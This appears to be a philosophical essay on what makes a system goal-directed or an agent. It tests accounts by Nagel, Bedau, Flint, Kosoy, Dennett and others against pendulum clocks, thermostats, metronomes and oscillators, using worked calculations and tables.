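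Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper but offered no conception of purpose of his own. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes an example from their reply in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the car is driven by a human being or by sensors and mechanical controls.

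The same comparison is useful for a clock. Suppose a person replaces the escapement, watches the pendulum against a scale, and pushes it by hand to keep the swing at 3°. As long as nothing disturbs the pendulum, it moves just as it would in a clock. If a knock doubles the energy of a pendulum with a Q of 100, the person sees that the swing is too wide and stops pushing, and friction brings it back to 3° in about 11 cycles. An escapement would keep pushing, so half the excess energy would remain after the same number of cycles. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by their behaviour alone, as Rosenblueth and Wiener would want. The difference arises because only the person uses the size of the error to decide whether to push. The final condition can't explain it, since both pendulums return to the same swing.

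In a rejoinder, Taylor agreed that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and supplied the missing account. He proposed that behaviour is purposive if the thing behaving desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "desires" and "believes" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also noted that in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry had published virtually the same theory as Rosenblueth and Wiener, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

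Taylor's account excludes clocks because they have no beliefs or desires. It also excludes the torpedo for this reason, unless a belief is simply whatever helps an observer predict behaviour, as Daniel Dennett later suggested. The account therefore can't explain why the torpedo seems so much more purposeful than the clock.

### What a thermostat does that an escapement doesn't

Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish two senses of "feedback". In the broad sense, a machine returns some of its output to its input, as when an amplifier's output strengthens its own signal. This is positive feedback, which adds to the input without correcting it. In the narrow sense, the margin of error relative to a goal controls the behaviour, and signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot. They hold that all purposeful behaviour needs this negative feedback at some point.

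Mayr (1970), in *The Origins of Feedback Control*, quotes a more formal definition that American electrical engineers adopted in 1951. A feedback control system maintains a prescribed relationship between two variables by comparing them and "using the difference as a means of control". A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of a room with a set value. Mayr credits the first thermostat to Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch engineer in England in the early seventeenth century, who needed a furnace with a constant temperature for his attempts to make gold. As the furnace grew hotter, expanding vapour pushed up a column of mercury, which raised a rod that closed a damper and cut the fire's air supply. When the furnace cooled, the mercury sank and the damper opened again.

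A house can also settle at a steady temperature without a thermostat. Suppose a heater would keep the house 30 °C warmer than the air outside if it ran all the time, but a timer runs it for only half of every hour. When it is 5 °C outside, the house settles at around 20 °C, for the same reason that a clock's pendulum settles into its usual swing. A thermostat set to 20 °C would give about the same result with the same heater. But when the temperature outside drops to −5 °C, the house with the timer settles at about 10 °C, while the thermostat runs the heater five-sixths of the time and keeps the house at 20 °C.

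An escapement is like the timer in the amount of energy it supplies. It pushes no harder when the pendulum swings in thick oil, so the swing shrinks. An electric switch that pushed the pendulum only when its swing fell below 3° would be like the thermostat. It would push more often in thick oil, and the swing would stay close to 3° as long as the switch had enough power.

The escapement has a causal loop, since the pendulum's motion releases the push and the push maintains the motion. But Jenkins writes that self-oscillation usually comes from *positive* feedback between the motion and its power source. *The Engineering of Purpose* argues that positive feedback can't establish control by itself because it drives a device to extremes, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker howls. In a self-sustained oscillator, a nonlinearity stops the amplitude from growing further.

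The van der Pol circuit's law for its amplitude r shows both effects. Near rest it is approximately r' = (m/2) r, and near the limit cycle, with r = 2 + s, it becomes

s' ≈ −ms,

so departures from the usual amplitude shrink. Someone who looks at the voltage near rest will find positive feedback, and someone who looks at the amplitude near 2 will find something that acts like negative feedback. The sign of the feedback therefore can't settle whether the circuit has a goal. What the circuit lacks is a comparison. No part of it holds the value 2 or measures the distance from it, and the amplitude depends on the voltage at which the tunnel diode stops feeding energy in.

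Machines with real negative feedback can oscillate too. In one example from the 1943 paper, a machine that follows a light overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots by more on the other side, until it misses the light completely. The paper compares this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely while lifting a glass of water to the mouth. Without enough damping, the feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies. Engineers call the result "hunting", which Jenkins lists as another name for self-oscillation. A device can therefore have both a goal and a limit cycle. The cycle interferes with the goal in a hunting machine, but in a simple thermostat it is a small, tolerable ripple around the set temperature.

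### Whether an escapement is a feedback device

The oldest feedback device that Mayr knew of was part of a water clock built by Ktesibios of Alexandria in the third century BC. In this clock, a steady trickle of water raised a float with a pointer. A second float, in a small supply vessel, kept the trickle steady by throttling the inflow whenever the water in the vessel rose too high. Mayr traces the history of feedback from this float valve, the thermostat and the automatic controls of windmills, but he leaves out the mechanical clock.

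Mayr's treatment of windmills suggests why. In 1745 Edmund Lee patented sails that a counterweight held against the wind. When the wind blew too hard, the sails tilted, which slowed the mill. Mayr denies that this is feedback control because nothing in the mechanism senses the mill's speed. The same patent included a fantail, a small wheel at the back of the mill. The wind turns this wheel only when the mill isn't facing the wind squarely, and the wheel then turns the mill until it is. Mayr does count the fantail as feedback control, and Bernstein and Bushnell (2002) report that it is his favourite controller. By this standard, an escapement doesn't control the size of the pendulum's swing, because it responds when the pendulum passes the release angle, however much further the pendulum goes.

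In *Politics and Pendula*, a review of a later book by Mayr, Shalizi contrasts machines that follow a built-in program regardless of outside events, such as timekeepers, with thermostats, which change their behaviour in response to what happens to them.

Bernstein and Bushnell, who edited an issue of a control engineering magazine on the history of their field, disagree. They write that the escapement regulates a clock's speed by using feedback, and that this keeps the clock precise even though its parts are imperfect. Viaro (2010), in *Feedback control in ancient clocks*, gives a mathematical argument for the same view. He analyses the medieval verge-and-foliot escapement, which has a weighted horizontal bar in place of a pendulum. A falling weight speeds up a toothed wheel until a tooth strikes a pallet on the bar's shaft, and the collision slows the wheel down. The faster the wheel turns,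 the harder the blow. If bearing friction is negligible and the tooth doesn't bounce, the wheel's speed ω just before each collision obeys

ω(i+1)² = λ²ω(i)² + γα,

where λ is the fraction of its speed that the wheel keeps in a collision, γ is its acceleration between collisions and α is the angle between neighbouring teeth. With Viaro's sample values (λ = 0.6, γ = 0.106 and α = 0.103, in radians and seconds), the speed settles at about 0.13 radians per second, with a collision every half-second. Without the escapement, the wheel would speed up indefinitely. Viaro concludes that the mechanism is a speed controller that takes a sample of the speed at each blow.

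His equation has the same form as the pendulum's energy map, E(n+1) = rE(n) + e, with λ² in place of r and γα in place of e. Anyone who accepts his equation as proof of feedback control should therefore accept that friction and regular pushes control the pendulum's swing. A falling raindrop would also have to count as feedback control, because air resistance grows with its speed until it balances the drop's weight. An engineer can draw a feedback loop for all of these systems.

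But the loop in Viaro's model doesn't keep the speed constant when the driving force changes. According to his equation, doubling the torque on the wheel makes it turn about 41% faster. A steam-engine governor is designed to prevent such changes. When the engine speeds up, the governor's two spinning weights fly outwards and partly close the steam valve.

A pendulum clock supports Bernstein and Bushnell better. The pendulum lets the wheel advance only one tooth per cycle, so a heavier weight can't make the wheel run ahead. The escapement thus maintains a prescribed relationship between two variables, as the 1951 definition requires. It is debatable whether the escapement also "uses the difference", because it only blocks the wheel until the pendulum swings back.

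Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which quantity the escapement is supposed to control. It can reasonably be said to control the wheel. It doesn't control the swing or the time on the dial in Mayr's sense, because nothing in the clock compares either one with a reference value. The choice matters for theories of purpose because, if any loop that reduces a departure counts as negative feedback, the clock becomes purposeful along with the raindrop, and the contrast with the torpedo is lost.

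### Making the disturbance and the correction independent

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a criterion of goal-directed behaviour that doesn't require inspecting a mechanism. On his account, such behaviour must be plastic, meaning it can reach the same state from different starting points or by different paths, and persistent, meaning it adjusts to disturbances that threaten to prevent that state. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl and a pendulum returning to rest pass both tests. He calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

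A running clock passes both tests too, for the same reasons it meets Flint's definition. Bedau also counts the endless swinging of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium that the pendulum persistently maintains, which is the same mistake Flint made about the satellite.

Flint was willing to call nearly all such systems optimizing, but Nagel refused to call them all goal-directed, because a term that applies to almost every process no longer distinguishes anything. Following Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 theory of goal-directed behaviour, he added a third condition, that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent, so that at any moment, within limits, the value of one is compatible with any value of the others. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, calls Nagel's three requirements reasonable.

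The third condition was meant to exclude a pendulum returning to rest. When the pendulum is at an angle θ, gravity pulls it back with a force mg sin θ, which is about 0.51 newtons for a one-kilogram bob at 3°. Someone holding the bob there must push with an equal force, so the size of the disturbance already fixes the size of the correction.

The regulation of water in the blood is different. Blood is normally about 90% water. If the proportion rises after an animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood. No law of physics rules out very watery blood with idle kidneys, so the body has to match kidney activity to the water content. A thermostat also meets the condition, since any room temperature is compatible with the heater being on or off.

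Whether a clock meets Nagel's condition depends on what counts as the correction. If a knock makes the swing too wide, friction narrows it, and the size of the swing determines the energy lost in a cycle, (1 − r)E. This correction is no more independent of the disturbance than gravity's pull on the resting pendulum. The escapement's push is independent, because the owner can hang a heavier weight on the clock whatever the swing. But the push is the same for wide and narrow swings, so it corrects nothing by itself. The clock therefore fails the condition as Nagel intended it. A pendulum with the electric switch would meet it, because the timing of its pushes depends on the swing only through the wiring.

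The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that genuinely goal-directed systems also fail the condition. In a healthy animal, the kidneys respond to the water in the blood, so the disturbance and the correction aren't independent. Nagel answered that a dependence doesn't count if the system itself produces it. His example was a steam-engine governor, whose arms can have any spread at any engine speed when the governor isn't connected to the engine.

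Bedau replies that the marble would then count as purposive again. If someone slices the sides off the bowl, the marble's position no longer determines the force on it, so that dependence was also due to the structure of the system. The same reply applies to the clock. With better bearings and no air, a wide swing would lose almost no energy, so even the link between swing and friction depends on the clock's construction and surroundings.

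Bedau considers six readings of the condition and rejects them all. The last column of the table shows how each reading applies to the size of a running clock's swing.

| Reading of the condition | Bedau's objection | Running clock |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes | Passes: the driving weight and the thickness of the oil vary separately |
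| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel bob above a magnet passes | Passes, if friction and the push both count |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail | Fails |
| The disturbance is independent of the correction | Most goal-directed systems fail | Fails |
| The same, apart from any balance the system itself produces | The marble in the bowl passes | Passes |
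| The causal link between them is not simple and direct | Elaborate chains of pendulums and magnets pass | Fails: friction acts directly on the swing |

Only the last row, if any, excludes the clock and the simpler equilibrium systems while keeping the kidneys. Bedau challenges it by imagining a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from another pendulum, over an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and the rubber band's temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. These causal connections are very indirect, but they don't give the pendulum a goal.

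This is a strong argument against complexity as a criterion, but a weaker one against Rosenblueth and colleagues, because none of these additions measures how far the pendulum is from a set position and acts on the difference. Bedau says in a note that definitions based on negative feedback face similar objections, but his examples here don't include a pendulum with a feedback controller. With one, it would be much less obvious that the pendulum still had no goal.

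Bedau thinks these theories leave out value. In this view, a system is goal-directed only if its behaviour is good for something with interests of its own, or if someone at least intended it to be. A marble in a bowl has no goal, but if an animal's organ of balance worked the same way, the marble's return to the bottom would serve the animal's goal of staying upright. By this standard, a kitchen clock can be part of a goal-directed system that includes its owner, but the flicker of a bundle of candles usually isn't goal-directed, because it benefits nobody.

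On this view, we can describe a clock with thick oil as going wrong, whereas a test based only on convergence implies that the clock has acquired a new goal, a narrower swing. But the view reverses the 1943 judgement, in which the clock's usefulness didn't count because it wasn't intrinsic to the machine's performance. It also allows two mechanically identical oscillators to differ in whether they serve a goal. In *Teleology*, Tugby agrees with Bedau that reductive accounts like Nagel's fail, but he looks for what they lack in the causal powers of things and leaves questions of value aside. He thinks thermostats are arguably goal-directed.

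## Retargeting, obstacles and learning as marks of an agent

Flint holds that agents are a subset of optimizing systems, but he never says exactly which subset. He describes two properties, besides robustness, in which optimizing systems differ. Duality is the extent to which the thing doing the optimizing can be distinguished from the thing it acts on. Retargetability is how readily a small change gives the system a different target. His examples and his readers' comments suggest two more candidates, overcoming obstacles and learning.

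### Telling the engine from its object

Flint illustrates duality with a robot moving a vase, where the robot is the engine of optimization and the vase is its object. If someone pushes the vase aside, the robot can fetch it, but cutting one wire in the robot may end the process. He suggests that a highly dualistic system may be robust to disturbances of the object but brittle to disturbances of the engine.

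A pendulum clock fits this description if the escapement and weight are the engine and the pendulum is the object. The clock recovers from a knock to the pendulum, but a broken tooth in the escapement can stop it. The van der Pol circuit divides in a similar way. The tunnel diode and its power supply keep the coil and capacitor oscillating, and the oscillation dies away if someone disconnects the diode and supply.

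The division is not perfect, because friction narrows a swing that is too wide, and most of that friction is in the air and the pivot, not in the escapement. The roles also depend on the target. The escapement drives the pendulum's swing, but the pendulum sets how fast the wheel turns, so if the target is the wheel's speed, the pendulum looks like the engine. A commenter in a related discussion noted that one can similarly describe a thermostat as controlling its surroundings or being controlled by them.

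One of Flint's readers suggested settling such questions with a measure of individuality, the amount of information a part shares with its own future state. In a clock, the pendulum would probably score highest. A pendulum with a Q of 10,000 keeps about 99.94% of its energy from one cycle to the next, and the escapement supplies the rest.

Even a rough division between an engine and the parts it acts on gives a clock more duality than a tree. Flint says that a tree has no separate engine, since every cell has its own copy of the DNA and a tree cut at the base of its trunk can grow a new one. Anyone who thinks trees are more like agents than clocks must therefore reject duality as a mark of agency. There are reasons to think trees are more like agents. Another reader pointed out that a tree presumably has to model its environment to some extent, whether or not one part of it does the optimizing.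 *Selection vs Control*, an essay on different meanings of "optimization", also treats something like a plant as a much more powerful optimizer than a bottle cap.

Duality is also misleading at the other end of the scale. A commenter imagined an AI system that keeps working when a server fails or some of its data is corrupted. This system is less brittle than an ordinary robot, but it is still the engine, with the rest of the world as its object. Flint agreed that duality is a poor guide to whether a system contains an AI. He even hoped for AI systems whose core would recover from damage, which would make them more like his tree.

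### Moving a metronome's weight

Retargetability looks more promising. Flint asks whether a microscopic change can turn a system into an equally robust optimizing system with a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but there is generally no microscopic change that would make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint cautiously suggests that this property may point towards something like the concept of an agent.

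A metronome has a control for changing its target. Its rod has a heavy weight M at a distance L below the pivot and a small sliding weight m at a distance l above it. If the rod itself weighs nothing, small swings have an angular frequency ω given by

ω² = g(ML − ml)/(ML² + ml²).

With M = 40 grams, L = 4 cm and m = 10 grams, sliding the small weight has the following effect. Each cycle contains two beats.

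| Height of the small weight | Beats per minute |
|---|---|
| 5 cm | 210 |
| 10 cm | 114 |
| 14 cm | 52 |
| 15 cm | 35 |

At each setting the metronome has a different limit cycle, to which it returns after a knock, but a tap with the same energy disturbs a slower rhythm more. This is because, for a given width of swing, the metronome's energy is proportional to ML − ml, which is one eleventh as large at 15 cm as at 5 cm. At 16 cm the two terms cancel, gravity no longer brings the rod upright, and the metronome stops working.

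The rating nut under the bob of a pendulum clock is a finer control. Raising the bob of a one-metre pendulum by a millimetre makes the clock gain about 43 seconds a day. The pendulum still swings through about 3°, and its speed rises by only 0.05%, so the nut hardly moves the target band in state space. It retargets the clock's rate, which matters to the owner, but not the size of its swing. The owner can change the swing by hanging a different driving weight. In the simple energy model, doubling that weight doubles the energy of each push and widens the swing to about 4.2°.

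None of these changes is microscopic. Moving the metronome's weight by a thousandth of a millimetre from the 10 cm mark changes the tempo by less than 0.002 beats per minute. Very small changes have large effects on a clock only when it is barely able to keep running. In D'Aniello and Oliveira's model, a swing can sustain itself only if h, which measures the escapement's push, is more than 4μ, where μ measures dry friction. Just above that limit, a tiny reduction in the push leaves rest as the only target. But a slight knock would already have stopped such a clock, so it was not robust before the change.

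The small size of the change doesn't explain what is special about the robot, however. Suppose an electronic metronome stores its tempo as a seven-digit binary number. A tempo of 60 is 0111100, and flipping the first digit gives 1111100, or 124. The device keeps the new beat as steadily as the old one, so it fully meets Flint's requirement. It also stores a representation of its target, which the wind-up metronome doesn't. Yet few people would say it is more of an agent than the wind-up one.

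The range of targets seems to matter more. A metronome's targets are all steady beats that differ only in tempo. A capable robot might carry the vase to any place in a house, wash it, or carry something else. The reader who proposed testing whether an object turns its environment into an optimizing system also proposed a measure of generality, based on how many tasks the object can solve, how diverse they are, and how well it performs them. Counting tasks is not enough, since a metronome has infinitely many possible tempos, so the proposal needs a measure of diversity, which the reader did not supply. A robot that can only slide a vase along a rail would score about as low as a metronome, which seems right.

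Retargetability also has a drawback as a requirement for agency. A robot with tamper-proof memory that stops anyone from changing its goal would be just as much an agent as an ordinary robot, despite being much less retargetable.

### Changing a target through the sensors

The location of the change needed to retarget a system may reveal more than its size. One of Flint's readers observed that an agent is easier to retarget through its sensors than through the parts it acts with. Someone who wants a warmer room can turn up the thermostat's dial or tamper with its sensor so that it reads too low, but a more powerful heater doesn't change the temperature at which the room settles. The reader wondered whether an agent's goal is located at the last point in the causal chain where a change alters the target.

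The clock's swing fails this test, because a heavier weight, the counterpart of a stronger heater, makes the swing wider. The escapement also has no separate sensor to tamper with, because the pallet that releases the tooth when the pendulum reaches a certain angle also delivers the push. The escapement still does more than a bottle cap, which *Selection vs Control* describes as having no meaningful sensors or actuators. An electric switch that triggered a push only when the pendulum's swing fell below 3° would pass the test. Stronger pushes would come less often and leave the swing near 3°, but moving the switch's contact outwards would widen the swing.

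The clock's rate gives a different answer. Doubling the driving weight slows the clock by only about 15 seconds a day, because wider swings take slightly longer, whereas a few turns of the rating nut can change the rate by minutes a day. By the reader's suggestion, the clock's goal would be its rate, and the goal's location would be the length of the pendulum. This is closer to what people build clocks for than a 3° swing is. But the pendulum's length doesn't measure anything, and a clock with the right rate still doesn't correct its hands. The test identifies the part that determines a target, but it doesn't show that the system uses information to reach that target.

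### Romeo, iron filings and a blocked pendulum

Flint also compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a sufficiently intelligent robot lifts it over. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

William James (1890) thought that a similar difference marked the presence of a mind. In *The Principles of Psychology*, he compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo can vary his path to reach the same end, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads them to the magnet.

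A clock with a 3° swing, whose escapement needs a swing of at least 2°, responds to interference as follows.

| Interference | Result |
|---|---|
| A knock widens the swing to 4° | The swing returns to 3° |
| The owner hangs a weight 20% heavier | The swing settles at about 3.3°, and the clock loses about 3 seconds a day |
| Someone stops the pendulum and releases it at 1° | The swing dies away |
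| A block keeps the pendulum within 1° of the vertical | The clock stops |
| The wheel seizes | The pushes cease and the swing dies away |

Like the filings, the clock does nothing to get past the block, and it still needs a push to start again after someone takes the block away. A van der Pol circuit does slightly better. It can't remove a wire that holds its voltage at zero, but stray voltages restart the oscillation once someone removes the wire.

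The block is not quite a fair test, though, because the clock's target is itself a path. Romeo's wall stands between him and Juliet, but the block cuts through the loop the pendulum is supposed to follow, so no detour could lead to a 3° swing while the block is there. A closer counterpart of the wall is the range of small swings between standing still and the usual swing. A motionless clock would have to get through that range to reach its target, and an ordinary clock can't. The van der Pol circuit has no such barrier, so it never needs a detour.

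Deliberate opposition is another demanding test. One of Flint's readers recalled that Dennett had distinguished random disturbances from adversarial ones and had called a system more agentic if it withstands more types. Suppose someone touches the pendulum once per cycle and removes an amount a of energy. With e for the energy of each push and r for the fraction left by friction, the usual energy becomes

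E* = (e − a)/(1 − r).

If each touch of a person's hand removes 60% of the energy the escapement supplies between touches, the pendulum's swing shrinks towards 1.9°, which is too small to release the escapement. At a Q of 10,000, each touch removes less than a two-thousandth of the pendulum's original energy, and the clock stops after a little over two hours. The swing recovers from a single knock that removes a hundred times as much. A robot guarding the clock could push the person's hand away.

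Persistence and plasticity are much easier tests to pass, and Nagel found them too weak by themselves. *Upper-directed systems* (Daniel McShea, 2012) defines them in terms of trajectories instead of end states, which suits oscillators well. A running clock passes both even under these definitions.

But McShea also asks what makes such behaviour possible. He answers that every apparently goal-directed system consists of something that moves within a larger structure, which directs it in a general way without determining its exact movements. His examples include a food-seeking organism and a torpedo. Such a structure is hard to find for a single clock. Gravity surrounds the pendulum, but with friction it directs the pendulum towards hanging still, not towards a 3° swing. The escapement helps maintain the swing, but it is a small mechanism that acts at particular angles. Two clocks on a wall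 may fit the account better, since the wall carries the knocks that bring the pendulums into opposition but does not contain either one's timing. On McShea's account, then, passing both behavioural tests does not settle what kind of organization explains the result.

### Taking a detour

Unlike a clock returning to its usual swing, Romeo may also have to move away from his goal at first, since he has to get round the wall to reach Juliet. Richard Watson's essay in *Biological Theory* makes this kind of delayed gratification central to agency. It involves giving up a short-term gain, or enduring short-term frustration, for a larger gain later. By contrast, the amplitude of the averaged van der Pol oscillator only ever moves towards 2.

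Whether a movement counts as a sacrifice depends on how progress is measured. As Romeo walks along the wall, his straight-line distance to Juliet grows, but the remaining length of his route shrinks. In the full van der Pol equation, the function V = (r² − 4)² can briefly rise before falling again, but this does not show that the oscillator is patient. Every attractor has some function that falls as the system approaches it, so a detour is evidence of delayed gratification only if the measure of progress was chosen for an independent reason.

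Watson supplies such a measure by considering the conflicts between a system's parts, which he calls frustrations. Three identical clocks at equal distances from one another provide a simple case. Each pair would settle into swinging in opposite directions, but three pendulums can't all oppose one another. D'Aniello and Oliveira found that they settle a third of a cycle apart instead. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are their phases, one can measure the remaining conflict by

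H = cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + cos(θ₂ − θ₃) + cos(θ₃ − θ₁).

H would be −3 if all three pairs were in perfect opposition, but its lowest possible value is −1.5, which the clocks reach when they are a third of a cycle apart. If each pair moves apart by the same sine rule as two clocks do, H falls continuously to this minimum. The clocks resolve a frustration, but they show no delayed gratification because the conflict never gets worse along the way.

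A system can get past an obstacle without any planning. If the valley shakes hard enough, the ball will sometimes jump a barrier that it couldn't roll over. Planning doesn't guarantee agency either. Another commenter pointed out that Google Maps can plan routes around obstacles on its map, but people usually think of it as a tool. A thermostat does far less computation, but it measures the actual temperature and directly controls a heater. If a website computed the thermostat's next action from readings that people typed in and only displayed the answer, the thermostat's apparent agency would disappear. On this view, finding a way around an obstacle is weak evidence of agency unless the system can act on what it finds.

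### Success in an unfamiliar environment

The reviewer who called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant proposed that agency is optimization plus learning. This was apparently Vanessa Kosoy, since the *2020 Review* on the online forum LessWrong lists a $200 prize for her review of Flint's essay. By her criterion, an agent can steer any universe in a class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She says that this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and that Yudkowsky means much the same by "cross-domain" intelligence.

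A clock also works in many environments, but only because its makers allowed for them. Warmth lengthens a steel pendulum, and a rise of 10 °C makes the clock lose about 5 seconds a day. In a gridiron pendulum, brass and steel rods expand in opposite directions and keep the bob at nearly the same height. The clock then keeps a steady rate in rooms whose temperature nobody knew beforehand. It does this without learning anything, because the same arrangement of rods works in all of them.

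Within limits, a thermostat can heat a room whatever the weather, but its response is fixed. If an electrician connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will switch the cooler on whenever the room is too cold and make the room colder. A learning controller could try both settings, detect that its action has the opposite effect from usual, and reverse its rule. Kosoy's criterion excludes the thermostat only if the class of environments is wide enough to include cases like this one.

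Some oscillators can learn a rhythm. Righetti, Buchli and Ijspeert (2006), in *Dynamic Hebbian learning in adaptive frequency oscillators*, gave an oscillator a rule for changing its own frequency in response to a periodic signal. For a weak signal with a single frequency, averaging over a cycle gives a simplified version of their equations:

ψ' = δ − k sin ψ, δ' = −k sin ψ.

Here ψ is the oscillator's phase lead over the signal, δ is the oscillator's own frequency minus the signal's, and k is the strength of the signal's influence, in suitable units. If the oscillator is ahead, the signal delays its phase and lowers its frequency. The only stable outcome is ψ = 0 and δ = 0, so the oscillator's own frequency comes to match the signal's.

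In an ordinary oscillator, δ never changes. Suppose its period is two seconds, the signal is 1% faster, and k is 0.05. The signal can pull the oscillator to the signal's frequency, but the oscillator stays about 39° behind and returns to its two-second period when the signal stops. With the learning rule, the lag disappears after some overshooting, which halves in size about every 28 seconds, and the oscillator keeps the new period when the signal stops.

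On a generous reading of Kosoy's criterion, this is optimization plus learning. The oscillator succeeds with many signals, no single fixed frequency would suit them all, and the designer doesn't have to know which one will come. One objection is that the oscillator adjusts only itself, but it is easy to make it act on something else. *Finding Resonance* (Buchli, Iida and Ijspeert, 2006) used adaptive oscillators to drive a robot with springy legs, so that the rhythm of its steps adjusted to the natural frequency of its body.

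The other objection is that the oscillator can learn only one number, and that its designers wrote the rule for learning it. Watson would probably raise this objection, because he wants a system's competence to belong to the system and not to its design. For him, this can involve knowledge that the system acquires through experience, as changes in the relationships among its parts. The adaptive oscillator changes the frequency of one part but not its connections. Kosoy can also answer that her class of universes should be much wider. Neither answer gives a sharp boundary, since one could add a second adjustable number, then a third.

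In Flint's terms, this kind of learning is convergence. If the state includes the oscillator's adjustable frequency as well as its motion, then for each fixed signal the larger system has an attractor on which the frequencies match. Kosoy's criterion also requires this to happen for many different signals, with a different attractor for each. An ordinary clock converges but fails this requirement, because it settles into the same swing whatever rhythm its owner wants.

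One commenter suggested that the main difference between optimization and agency is that an agent has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Neither a clock nor an adaptive oscillator makes such a choice. Suppose five outcomes, from worst to best, are A, B, C, D and E. One action gives B with a probability of 30% and D with 70%, and another gives A with 40% and E with 60%. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, both actions average 2.4 points, but if E is worth 5, the second is better. The order of the outcomes doesn't settle the choice, so an agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

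It is less clear that an agent must keep learning. A chess program whose training has ended can beat opponents it has never played, even if it stores nothing from one game to the next. The program is an agent within chess if agency means success in environments that nobody specified in advance, but it is not an agent if agency means learning while in use. The adaptive oscillator, though much simpler, might be an agent under the second definition.

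## Tests based on prediction and counterfactual change

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for goals that doesn't depend on how a system works inside. Under this test, a system has goals if we can predict its behaviour better by ascribing goals to it than from its mechanism or design. One of his main examples was a chess program. Nobody could work out its next move from the physics of its circuits, but anyone who understands the position and assumes the program wants to win can make a good guess.

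### Predicting a clock from its design

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the system's present state. From the design stance, one assumes that it will behave as its makers designed it to. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do.

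John McCarthy's notes *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990) call a motel alarm clock Dennett's classic example of the design stance. A traveller sets the clock and it wakes him, without his asking how it keeps time. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a page for philosophy students, makes the same point about a clockwork clock. Someone could calculate from the state of its parts that it will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes, but knowing that it is a clock is enough to predict this. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett remarks that people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

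One could also take the intentional stance and say that the clock knows the time and wants to show it. As long as nothing disturbs the clock, this gives the same prediction as reasoning from its design. If someone moves the hands ten minutes forward, a rational agent that wanted to show the right time would move them back, but an ordinary clock stays ten minutes fast, as its design predicts. The intentional stance therefore adds nothing when the clock is undisturbed and gives a wrong prediction after a disturbance, so by Dennett's test the clock doesn't want to show the right time.

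The clock might still have a different goal, such as a 3° swing. Deciding this requires a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose to measure it with probabilities. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and describes the system in two ways. As a device, it follows some rule that turns inputs into outputs. As an agent, it has some goal and usually chooses the best action for it. Each description is a weighted average over many possible rules or goals, and each assigns a probability to the recorded behaviour. If both descriptions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

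P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent description and M_d its probability under the device description.

Three informal examples compare goal-based and mechanical descriptions. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the set value" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while the goal-based description is just that it tries to win.

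Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules. An agent could have only four goals, one for each balloon. The device and agent descriptions both allowed for mistakes. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves and calculated −ln P for each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

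| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference in the first row makes the device description more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. In the third row, the agent description is more probable even though the route is nearly twice as long as necessary, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The result in the fourth row depends on letting the agent change its goal along the way. Without that, the agent description's figure is 92.14, and the device description is more probable. A path along the walls was also classified as a device's.

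Of these cases, the triangle running in circles is the most like a clock. It seems to show that the method would classify a clock as a device, but this result depends on the list of goals. Every agent the method considered sought balloons, so the only alternative was to classify the triangle as an agent that was very bad at seeking them.

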